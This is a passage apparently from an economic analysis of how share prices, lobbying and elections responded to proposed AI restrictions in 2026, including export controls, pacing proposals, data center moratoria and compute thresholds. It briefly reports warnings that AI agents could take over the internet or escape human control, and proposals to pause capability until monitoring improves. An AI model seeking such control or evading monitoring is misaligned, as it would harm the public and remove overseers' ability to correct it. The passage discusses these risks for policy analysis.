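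The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic added a classifier, a program that screens for attempts to exploit software (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). Users began regaining access on July 1, 19 days after the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). As in Italy, the company returned its product to the market by changing it. The order limited who could use two finished models but did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones. The case is therefore better evidence of how companies respond to safety conditions than of how they would respond to a limit on frontier training.

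Anthropic was still private, so investors could react only through companies that owned part of it, mainly Amazon and Alphabet. The order arrived after the stock market had closed for the weekend. On Monday the S&P 500 rose 1.65 percent, the Nasdaq rose 3.07 percent, and communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet, rose 2.42 percent. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks extend gains as oil tumbles on Iran deal* (2026) attributed the gains to a peace agreement with Iran and enthusiasm for technology shares. SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI, rose almost 20 percent, but it had gone public only the Friday before. Alphabet and Amazon fell on June 22, while the models were still offline. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026) attributed that drop to worries about spending on AI.

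Even without the other news, an event study would probably have detected no effect. Suppose a company worth $4 trillion owns 14 percent of an AI developer worth $500 billion, and an order cuts the developer's value by a fifth. The shareholder loses $14 billion, or 0.35 percent of its own value, which is well within the normal daily movement of its stock.

On June 26 OpenAI said it was restricting the release of a new model at the government's request. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest listed shareholder with a stake of about a quarter, rose 5.71 percent that day, while Alphabet fell 2.19 percent and Nvidia 1.64 percent. The restriction is unlikely to have caused Microsoft's gain. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as AI trade faces renewed pressure* (2026) mentions the restriction alongside rising memory prices, the prospect of higher interest rates and a report that OpenAI might delay its stock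 market listing.

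## How markets and AI companies reacted to slowdown proposals in 2026

The government restricted particular models in June, but other news obscured any effect on share prices. The autumn news was about slowing AI as a whole. On September 12 Dario Amodei called on developers to pace their work. On September 23 Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence. On November 3 voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centers and backed limits in 40. AI shares fell after Amodei's call and much further after the vote, but investors had other reasons to sell both times.

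### Amodei's call

Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, so investors could first trade on it on Monday, September 14. He cited the risk of losing control of AI systems, their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. By Monday his main rivals had backed him, with Sam Altman writing "I agree with Dario" and Elon Musk writing "Dario is right", as Tiarsmith (2026) reports in *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls*. Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping. As of Monday morning, no company had announced any change to its plans.

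Governments were less receptive. President Trump called the push a conspiracy that pleased only China, and told an AI conference that the idea of robots taking over was a hoax. Chinese state media described the proposal as an American strategy to contain China, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. AI shares fell anyway:

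| Company or sector | Business | Change on September 14 |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Large investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| ASML | Machines for making chips | −6% |
| Intel | Processors | −5.6% |
| Micron | Memory chips | −5.3% |
| AMD | AI chips | −4% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4% |
| SpaceX | Rockets, and owner of xAI | −2% |
| TSMC | Makes chips for other companies | −1.2% |
| Communication services | Sector that includes Alphabet and Meta | +2.8% |
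| Adobe | Design software | +5.3% |
| Intuit | Tax and accounting software | +5.5% |
| Autodesk | Engineering software | +7.8% |

Half of these figures come from Choe's Associated Press report, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026). The figures for Intel and Micron come from Liu's *综述丨人工智能股大跌拖累美国股指走低* (2026), and those for the sector come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). The figures for AMD, ASML and TSMC come from The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026), which puts SoftBank's fall at 13 percent.

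The S&P 500 fell only 0.5 percent that day, so Nvidia's abnormal return hardly depends on how strongly its shares move with the market. It is −2.9 percent with a beta of 1 (the *b* in the market model) and −2.5 percent with a beta of 1.8. Nvidia lost about as much when the government announced the Diffusion Rule and the license requirement for the H20 chip, and both policies were gone within four months. A fall of this size is also well within the normal range of Nvidia's daily moves.

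The pattern across companies is better evidence that investors were pricing in a slowdown. More stocks in the S&P 500 rose than fell. The software companies that gained had fallen earlier in the year because investors feared that AI-powered competitors would undercut them, and slower progress would give these companies more time. Alphabet and Meta spend heavily on chips and data centers, so a slowdown that every developer observed would let them spend less without falling behind. David Wagner, a portfolio manager quoted by Liu, said that slower growth in AI spending might hurt earnings but would leave companies with more free cash.

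Some press figures exaggerate this split. Tiarsmith's summary reports that Meta rose 7 percent and Nvidia fell 8 percent after the three executives spoke, but the article gives those figures as changes over the previous week, most of which came before the essay.

Other news could explain part of the losses. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5 percent for the first time in nearly three years, oil was above $105 a barrel, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that Wednesday at 88 percent. But these don't explain why Autodesk rose 7.8 percent while Micron fell 5.3 percent. SoftBank's fall was the biggest in the table, but it is the least reliable measure of what a slowdown would cost, because Altman had also said that weekend that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public, probably until 2027. That delayed a large payoff for OpenAI's investors, including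 SoftBank.

In the essay, Amodei also warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. An investor who believed him might sell for fear of accidents and lawsuits, even if no government or company slowed AI down.

If the whole −2.5 percent reflected a higher chance of a serious slowdown, though, the implied loss from such a slowdown would be half of Nvidia's value if the essay raised that chance by 5 percentage points, or a quarter if it raised it by 10. Choosing between these estimates would require betting odds like those on the Waxman-Markey climate bill. Either loss would be far larger than the roughly 1 percent that Meng estimated for American companies under that bill.

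The day before trading opened, analysts expected any weakness in chip shares to be short-lived because demand for computing still exceeded supply, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026). They were right at first, as Nvidia reached a record value of about $5.7 trillion around the start of October, less than three weeks after the essay.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

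The bill went much further than Amodei had. Besides the ban and the pause, it would have required federal approval before developers could deploy advanced systems. Current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a Google DeepMind engineer who said he was speaking for himself. But Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

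For a bill like this, a flat share price is almost meaningless. Suppose the bill would halve Nvidia's value if it became law, and its introduction raised the chance of that by one percentage point. Nvidia's shares should then fall 0.5 percent. They move about 3 percent on an ordinary day, so a one-day fall must reach nearly 6 percent to be statistically significant. An event study would therefore detect the bill's effect only if its chance of becoming law rose by about 12 percentage points in a single day.

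A ban on superintelligence might be the costliest restriction anyone has proposed for AI, but it would produce one of the smallest announcement effects because investors don't expect it to pass. This is an extreme case of the Rule B problem from the comparison of past restrictions. Nvidia's record high about a week after the bill is consistent with a negligible chance of passage, but it isn't evidence of how hard the industry would fight if passage became a real possibility.

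### The data center votes

The November votes were different because voters adopted restrictions. The measures were local, and most concerned electricity, water and utility bills rather than the dangers of AI. They still count as compute limits, since developers can't run chips without a building and a power supply. Democrats also won control of Congress that day, as well as the governorship of Texas, where Gina Hinojosa had promised an immediate moratorium on new data center approvals until the state had protections for power and water. Wells Fargo estimates that Texas has 27 percent of the data center capacity planned in the United States, measured in gigawatts (Mollman, 2026, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*).

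On Wednesday, November 4, the S&P 500 gained 1.6 percent and the Dow Jones index gained 3 percent, its best day after a midterm election in 44 years. But the companies closest to the data center business fell steeply. Vistra, which generates electricity, lost 14 percent, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, lost 13 percent. Nvidia lost about 3 percent, and some of the largest technology companies rose. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, explains that a slowdown in permits would hurt companies that build and rent out data centers before it reached their big customers.

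The chip makers followed on Thursday. The closing figures below come from Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, except for Micron's, which is Mollman's:

| Company or index | Change on November 5 |
|---|---|
| AMD | −17.3% |
| Micron | −17% |
| CoreWeave (rents out AI computing) | −9.8% |
| Nvidia | −9.3% |
| GE Vernova (power equipment) | −7.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −5.5% |
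| S&P 500 | −4.4% |
| Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Alphabet | −2% to −4% each |

That day was the S&P 500's worst since President Trump announced his tariffs in April 2025. All 11 of its sectors closed lower, although four had been up earlier. Shares of the four big AI buyers also fell, but less than the index did.

On Friday, AMD rose about 11 percent, recovering roughly half of its Thursday loss. Nvidia rose 3 percent, recovering less than a third, and Micron rose 5 percent, recovering about a quarter.

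### Working out Nvidia's loss

Nvidia fell 9.3 percent on November 5, but its abnormal return depends almost entirely on the assumed beta. With a beta of 1, the market model predicts a fall of 4.4 percent, so the abnormal return is −4.9 percent. With a beta of 1.8, the predicted fall is 7.9 percent and the abnormal return is −1.4 percent. With the beta of 2 used in the export control table, the abnormal return is −0.5 percent.

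Adding the days on either side changes the picture:

| | November 4 | November 5 | November 6 | Three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | +1.6% | −4.4% | +0.3% | −2.5% |
| Nvidia | −3% | −9.3% | +3% | −9.3% |
| Abnormal return, beta of 1 | −4.6% | −4.9% | +2.7% | −6.8% |
| Abnormal return, beta of 1.8 | −5.9% | −1.4% | +2.5% | −4.8% |

If Nvidia's shares normally move 1.8 times as much as the market (a beta of 1.8), their worst day relative to the market was Wednesday. They fell by only 3 percent that day, but the market rose, so they should have gained nearly 3 percent. On this reading, the votes hurt Nvidia's shares on the first day after the election, as they did Vistra's and Vertiv's, and Nvidia's fall on Thursday was mostly what its beta would predict from the fall in the whole market.

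That reading is probably wrong, because the general collapse was largely in AI shares. If the data center votes caused that collapse, subtracting the index's fall also subtracts part of the votes' effect. This problem is common when the firms being studied are large enough to move the index. Nvidia alone makes up a large part of the S&P 500, and it pulled the index down more than any other stock that day.

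A hypothetical split of the index shows how large the error could be. Suppose companies that depend on AI make up 40 percent of the index and fell 8 percent on average, while the other 60 percent fell 2 percent, which together give the observed fall of 4.4 percent. If the index would have fallen 2 percent without the votes, the model should predict a fall of 3.6 percent for Nvidia at a beta of 1.8, and the abnormal return is −5.7 percent instead of −1.4. Even −5.7 percent may understate the loss, since a collapse in AI spending would also hurt banks, builders and shareholders' willingness to spend, which would lower the other 60 percent. If the votes caused the entire fall in the index, Nvidia's loss from them that day was the full 9.3 percent.

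Both standard estimates, −4.9 and −1.4, therefore understate the effect if the votes moved the index. They could still overstate it if something else hurt chip makers in particular.

### What else happened that week

Several other things did happen:

- **Earnings.** Qualcomm and Arm fell by about 11 percent on Thursday after weak results from technology companies. AMD published its results on Tuesday evening, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks trade mixed as chips rebound* (2026), so investors had already had all of Wednesday to trade on them. AMD's own report is a poor explanation for a 17.3 percent fall on Thursday, unless investors reread it in the light of its competitors'.
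- **The election.** A Democratic Congress could also mean different taxes, antitrust policy and drug prices. The Wednesday rally suggests that investors at first liked the result, perhaps because they expected a divided government to change little.
- **Oil.** The price fell more than 8 percent on Wednesday, which helped the market, and rebounded on Thursday.
- **Doubts about AI spending.** Investors had been nervous about the price of AI shares since before September.

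The economic news was good that Thursday. Fewer Americans claimed unemployment benefits, productivity grew faster than economists had expected, and bond yields fell. The AI explanation is more convincing because the usual causes of a market crash were missing, but it has to account for a delay. Investors knew the vote results on Wednesday morning, and if they had understood them at once, chip makers would have fallen with Vistra. Either investors took a day to work out how a shortage of data centers would affect chip sales, or earnings reports and overnight falls in Asia set off a sell-off that the votes only helped to explain afterward. In South Korea, home to the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, the main index closed down 5.28 percent before New York opened on Thursday.

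The size of the fall is also hard to justify from Texas alone. If Texas permanently blocked all of its planned data centers and none moved to another state, Nvidia would lose at most about 27 percent of its future sales, even if it sold only to American data centers. A 9.3 percent fall would then mean that the election had made this extreme outcome 34 percentage points more likely. Hinojosa promised only a pause, and developers can build elsewhere, so investors must have either expected limits to spread to many more states or overreacted. Dan Ives, a technology analyst known for his optimism about the sector, told Mollman that investors were behaving as if the Democrats' win would end the construction boom. Chip shares partly recovered on Friday, which fits his view, but they soon lost those gains.

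Two weeks later, on November 18, *S&P 500 losing streak hits five days* (Choe, 2026) reported the index's longest run of losses since June. Nvidia had fallen 2.9 percent even though its earnings beat expectations. The next day AI shares fell again on worries that the boom might be over, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026), and by November 25 ABC News reported that the pullback had eased. An event window that ran to the end of the month would therefore treat the market's reaction to a debate about AI's profits as a reaction to some local votes, so three days is about as long a window as the evidence allows.

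### What became of the promises

Hinojosa takes office in January 2027, so her moratorium was still a campaign promise in early December. A Texas governor has fairly little power to act alone, and a general halt would probably need the legislature or the state's utility regulators. The industry therefore has some time to bargain, and in the older cases such time usually helped the firms that opposed a rule.

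The first responses to the votes sounded more like bargaining than an attempt to overturn them. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, said it would work with residents, local leaders, and governments at every level. In October, before the election, Trump had already suggested that companies pay communities or residents a "dividend" for accepting a data center. Germany used public money to pay power companies for closing plants, whereas under Trump's proposal companies would pay the people who bear the costs. The dividend might work well against local limits, since it could cover the higher electricity bills that some residents object to, but it would do little to win over people who voted for a limit because they fear superintelligence.

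Trump blamed the Democrats for the crash and said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". His opposition makes federal limits unlikely while he is president, but governors and counties can refuse building permits without his consent.

Members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose their seats than those who opposed them, according to a *Newsweek* analysis that Mollman cites. This difference may mostly reflect party, because Republicans were more favorable to data centers than Democrats were and did badly that night for many reasons. The parties also differed more on data centers than on other AI questions. The 40 local votes are stronger evidence of what the public wants, because the ballot questions were only about data centers.

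### Lobbying before and after

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22 percent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) from the government watchdog group POGO. They have spent about $37 million since the beginning of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than any other big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

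The growth comes mainly from the AI developers. In the first half of the year, OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its to $3.53 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* article. In Kerr and colleagues' data, firms rarely start lobbying, and those that do lobby continue at much the same level. OpenAI and Anthropic look like exceptions, two young firms paying to build Washington offices because they expect to need them for years.

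This lobbying spending is tiny compared with the money at stake. Nvidia was worth a little under $5 trillion before the November 5 sell-off and lost roughly $450 billion that day, about 60,000 times what the three companies had spent on lobbying in the third quarter.

The sell-offs can't have caused much of the increase in lobbying, because the third quarter ended on September 30, 18 days after Amodei's essay, a week after the Sanders-Casar bill, and five weeks before the November crash. The government's order against Anthropic's models in June is a more likely cause, at least for Anthropic. Congress was also considering at least 99 AI bills, about half of them meant to reduce harms. Companies may also have been lobbying for contracts or for rules, since POGO notes that some of them favor more oversight. Lobbying reports don't show which side a company took.

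### Super PACs and the election

The industry put much more money into the election through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI developers, their executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). By election day, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

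The money came from two networks with opposing goals. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Kang found that energy lobbies on opposite sides canceled out about a fifth of each other's efforts. In this case, both sides belong to the same small industry.

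Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over one House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who helped write New York's law on frontier AI developers, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who also supports regulation and campaigned on AI safety.

After that the networks became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance watchers told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. The most it spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to Annie Andrews,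 who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Broader counts of the election results combine AI spending with cryptocurrency spending, which made up about two-thirds of the two industries' $250 million. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White 2026) found that the side the industries backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, with $74.7 million spent on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. Their overall win rates were much higher only because most of the races were in safe seats. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026), the biggest crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of 18 competitive races.

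These losses don't prove that the money was useless. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost, but Republicans lost almost everywhere that year, and nobody can say how these candidates would have done without the help. The super PACs also spent the money on candidates for Congress, where Trump could block most restrictions anyway. The industry lost elsewhere, as voters adopted limits county by county and elected governors who had promised more limits.

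### What the order of events can show

Political spending mostly came before the share-price losses. If the losses had driven the spending, it should have come afterward and from the companies that lost most. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, more than a year before either sell-off, and the networks spent most heavily in the primaries. In the seven weeks between the September sell-off and the election, the networks mostly avoided the contested races, even though AI companies had fresh evidence of what a slowdown might cost them.

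This doesn't refute the link, because companies can spend money on a threat they foresee long before it appears in share prices. The industry may have expected restrictions in 2025, before the sell-offs revealed the expected loss to investors. The caution in the autumn is also consistent with the link, because the networks had come to expect that open support would hurt their candidates, and even a firm with a lot to lose won't pay for a campaign that backfires. Opponents of climate policy also spent less in 2022 than in 2009, possibly because they expected to lose.

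The companies that lost the most value and the largest donors match even less well than the dates do. The companies whose shares fell furthest in November sell electricity, power equipment, memory and chips. The largest donors are investors in private companies and the people who run those companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares in September, so an event study can't measure their losses. Anthropic's money also went to the side that wants more regulation, though a slowdown would affect its own business directly. A test like Meng and Rode's would need to compare each company's loss with its own spending on the same restriction.

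Part of that test will be possible for data centers after January 20, 2027, when federal lobbying reports for October to December are due. These will be the first to cover the weeks after the vote. If losses lead to lobbying, Vistra, Vertiv, CoreWeave, AMD and Micron should have raised their lobbying spending by more than the companies whose shares barely fell. Going by Kerr and colleagues' results, most of the increase should come from companies that already had lobbyists. The reports won't cover lobbying in Texas or in the counties that voted, which is where the limits are.

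## What this implies for limits on compute and frontier training

No government has yet limited AI compute or frontier training in general, so a forecast has to rely on evidence from older industries and from the narrower AI restrictions since 2022. The table applies that evidence to five kinds of limit, by judgment rather than calculation. It lists caps on all chip sales separately from caps on sales to China, because the first would hold back American AI developers and the second might help them. The last column gives the most likely outcome while Donald Trump is president.

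| Limit | Who would lose most | Concentration | Who might gain | Closest past case | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on all chip sales | Nvidia and its suppliers | Very high | Owners of existing chips | Nicotine cap | Blocked |
| Cap on chip sales to China | Nvidia, AMD | Very high | American developers, Chinese chip makers | Export controls since 2022 | Diluted in trade talks |
| Data center moratorium | Builders, power and equipment firms | Medium | Owners of existing data centers | German coal closures | Diluted by states, kept by many counties |
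| Ban or permit above a training threshold | A handful of developers, chip makers | High | Developers that need less compute | Bank size threshold | Blocked, though reporting duties survive |
| Pacing of capability gains | Leading developers, chip makers | High | Big buyers of chips | Broadcast cigarette ad ban | Voluntary, with the binding version delayed |
| Testing before release | Developers | High, but small losses | Testing firms, large developers | 2009 tobacco law | Diluted, then kept |

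When a county refuses a data center, the developer loses little if the next county will take it, so nobody has much reason to spend a lot on any single vote. A statewide halt in Texas would cost far more, and companies would probably bargain, for example by offering to pay for their own power supply. The opposing view is that, after the November votes, moratoria could spread faster than the industry can make deals.

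Testing has the broadest support. Democrats plan to require independent tests of advanced systems once they take over Congress in January (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would have let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

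How much testing sets a developer back depends on how long it delays the release. If a developer is three months ahead of its rivals, a four-week delay uses up almost a third of its lead. A test that runs alongside training uses up much less. A release rule would also miss the models that developers keep for their own use. Anthropic has published scores for three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November one is much more capable than anything it sells, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

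### A cap on chip sales

Suppose Nvidia sells 10 million AI chips a year for $40,000 each, and each one costs $10,000 to make, for a profit of $300 billion. A new law then halves the number it may sell. At the old price its profit would also halve, but buyers would bid the price up. At $55,000 a chip, Nvidia would earn $225 billion, a quarter less, and at $70,000 its profit would not fall. The companies that make the chips and memory for Nvidia would be worse off, because they would have idle factories and little power to raise their prices.

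Even a cap that only froze sales at today's level would be expensive for Nvidia's shareholders, since much of the share price reflects expected growth. If investors expect profits to grow 5 percent a year forever and discount them at 10 percent, the company is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.05), or 20 times its annual profit. Without growth, it is worth 1/0.10, or 10 times. Under these assumptions, a freeze would halve the company's value unless chip prices rose.

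Nvidia was worth roughly $4.5 trillion after the November 5 sell-off, so a milder loss of a quarter of its value would cost it about $1.1 trillion. Kang found that energy lobbying changed a law's chances by an average of 0.05 percentage points. Even a change that small would be worth $550 million to Nvidia, about 70 times what Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the third quarter. Nvidia would have reason to fight the law even if no other chip company did.

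Some large companies might not oppose a cap on new chips. A cap would let cloud companies charge more rent for the chips they already own, and it would make it harder for newcomers to catch up with them. This gain would fade as the old chips became obsolete, but it could divide the industry while Congress was writing the bill.

The China argument would probably matter more. An American cap would not bind Huawei, so opponents could say it handed the market to a rival. With exports to China, national security is a reason for the restriction, which helps explain why some controls have lasted since 2019. But the president can loosen export controls in return for something else, as he did with the H20 chip in 2025. Congress could prevent this by writing the controls into law, but Trump would have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of both chambers would have to override his veto.

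### A threshold on training runs

The Sanders-Casar bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act, would set up a permit system for advanced AI. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, a secretary of artificial intelligence would define "advanced" and could adjust the definition as the technology changed. Developers would have to give the secretary complete access to their data centers and computer systems, and the secretary's department could bar people from the industry for ten years.

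If the definition relied on compute, officials would have trouble deciding where to set the threshold. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in early December that the company had trained most of this year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases far fewer. A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ would not have covered these models. California's law on frontier developers uses the same number, although it also counts computation used to modify a model later. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more models, but also more companies that are far from the frontier.

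The right threshold also falls as training becomes more efficient. Suppose developers halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every eight months. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would then take 10²⁶ in 16 months, and a developer could train it legally. To keep the same effect, officials would have to cut the threshold to a quarter of its original level over those 16 months.

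Banks had to win a vote in Congress in 2018 to raise the threshold for strict supervision. Opponents of a compute threshold could win by doing nothing, because the threshold would lose its effect unless somebody kept lowering it. The Sanders-Casar bill lets the secretary adjust the threshold, which would make lowering it faster, but a later secretary could raise it just as quickly.

Developers might not lose money from a threshold that bound all of them. Suppose two developers each earn $50 billion, and either could spend $20 billion to train a larger model that would bring in $10 billion from new customers. If only one trained it, that company would also take $30 billion of profit from its rival. If both did, neither would gain at the other's expense, and each would earn $40 billion, which is $10 billion less than if a threshold had stopped them both.

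- If neither trains the larger model, each earns $50 billion.
- If one does, it earns $70 billion and the other earns $20 billion.
- If both do, each earns $40 billion.

Each company does better by training, whatever the other does, so both train and both end up $10 billion poorer than under a ban. Cigarette companies had the same problem with advertising, but their advertising mostly moved smokers between brands, whereas better AI models also attract new customers. If the new customers were worth $30 billion instead of $10 billion, each company would earn $60 billion when both trained, and a ban would cost each of them $10 billion. Investors who have paid trillions of dollars for AI shares presumably expect the market to grow a lot.

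A compute threshold would also hurt companies most if their main advantage is having more chips than anyone else, and least if they get good results from smaller runs. If McCandlish is right, Anthropic belongs to the second group, and critics would surely point that out. Anthropic has not asked for a compute threshold, though.

An outright ban will almost certainly fail while Trump is president. Requirements to report large training runs have a much better record because they put little burden on developers.

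### The November and December proposals

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of the training data, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects the next big change in ability between 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing the next piece of code from about 2.7 equally likely options, and a loss of 0.69 is equivalent to choosing from two.

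Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass a certain loss until their ability to monitor AI behavior reached a specific milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea on November 30 and added that limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. But each developer measures loss on its own code, so the numbers aren't comparable. A company with repetitive code would report a lower loss than one with varied code, even if their models were equally good. Loss also misses some gains in capability. In Kaplan's data, GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024, both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. The difference came from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warned that a cap on pretraining would encourage more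 reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

In his reply, Kaplan also discusses outside checks, which neither OpenAI post mentions. He suggests both independent testers and evaluators who work inside the companies, and thinks scrutiny by regulators might deter companies from gaming the measure.

The closest precedent is the cigarette companies' 1969 offer to stop broadcast advertising, which depended on an antitrust exemption. Amodei likewise wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. But anyone could check whether a cigarette commercial had aired, while checking a developer's loss requires access to its private code and models. Defining perplexity would therefore matter as much as defining speculation did in the Volcker rule, and companies know far more about the details than officials do.

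Without a law, the agreement would depend on goodwill. In September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord mentions future laws only vaguely, and the companies can argue that their voluntary commitments make a law unnecessary.

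### Sincere concern or protection from rivals

If leading developers asked for limits in order to hold back their rivals, as Stigler's theory suggests, they would probably ask for rules that bind everyone and avoid burdens that fall only on them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted such burdens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier.

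Anthropic has already started on parts of a slowdown. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to help develop better ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI paused its own work in September. Employees have less to gain than their companies from restrictions on rivals, and in July more than 1,200 of them at the leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

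OpenAI has also argued for exempting smaller developers. In 2023 its leaders called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems but didn't want similar standards for technology far below that level. A rule with that exemption protects leading companies less than a rule that burdens every developer.

Sceptics have good evidence too. Brockman's money went to a super PAC that wants light regulation, and critics quoted by Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's policy ideas in April as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". The Decoder points out that OpenAI lists building an automated AI researcher as one of its three goals, in the same blog post that asks for a coordinated slowdown. Nobody outside Anthropic can check what the six-week delay cost, and Amodei himself says that responsible practices help the company recruit.

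Both explanations may be true of the same company, as they may have been of Philip Morris in 2009. For a forecast, it matters more which limits the developers would support once Congress had written them down. They will probably back testing and reporting, which they already do to some extent. Support for a hard cap is untested, because none of them has yet faced a serious one.

### Other ways in which AI is different

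Much of the loss from an AI limit would fall on suppliers, whereas in tobacco it fell on the companies that made the product. This makes resistance stronger, because chip and equipment makers lose sales and don't share the developers' worries about losing control of their models. But the suppliers' interests differ from one another. A moratorium on data centers hurts Vertiv immediately and Nvidia later, so their joint opposition could collapse, as the British banks' did.

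Anthropic went public in November, so an event study will be able to measure its losses directly from around May 2027, when there will be enough earlier returns to fit the market model. OpenAI is still private. Altman said in September that it would not list its shares until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expects public shareholders to make caution harder.

If he is right, developers will resist limits more as they go public. But private investors have resisted limits too, as Andreessen and Horowitz's political donations show. Anthropic's prospectus warned buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so its shareholders can't easily complain that caution surprised them.

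Index funds spread the losses over millions of savers. A saver with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund lost $4,400 on November 5. By Olson's argument, no saver would pay for a lobbyist over that sum, so spreading the losses weakens organized resistance. But savers vote, and a falling market gives politicians a reason to blame whoever proposed the limit. The funds also own companies that a slowdown would help. The index barely fell on September 14, when AI shares dropped after Amodei's first essay, so the average saver may have much less at stake than headlines about chip makers suggest.

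Rivalry with China is the strongest argument for opponents of limits, because it turns a dispute over company profits into one about national security. Cigarette makers and banks had no argument as strong. Amodei partly accepts it, calling a complete stop infeasible and undesirable and saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The opposing view is that the two governments share an interest in avoiding accidents. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is much less than a shared limit, but it weakens the argument that China will never cooperate.

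### How AI rules have fared so far

Rules that companies can afford have mostly survived, and expensive ones have been slower to arrive or weaker when they did.

| Rule | What happened | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it in 2024 | Blocked |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Kept |
| New York's RAISE Act | Maximum first fine cut from $10 million to $1 million; takes effect in January 2027 | Diluted |
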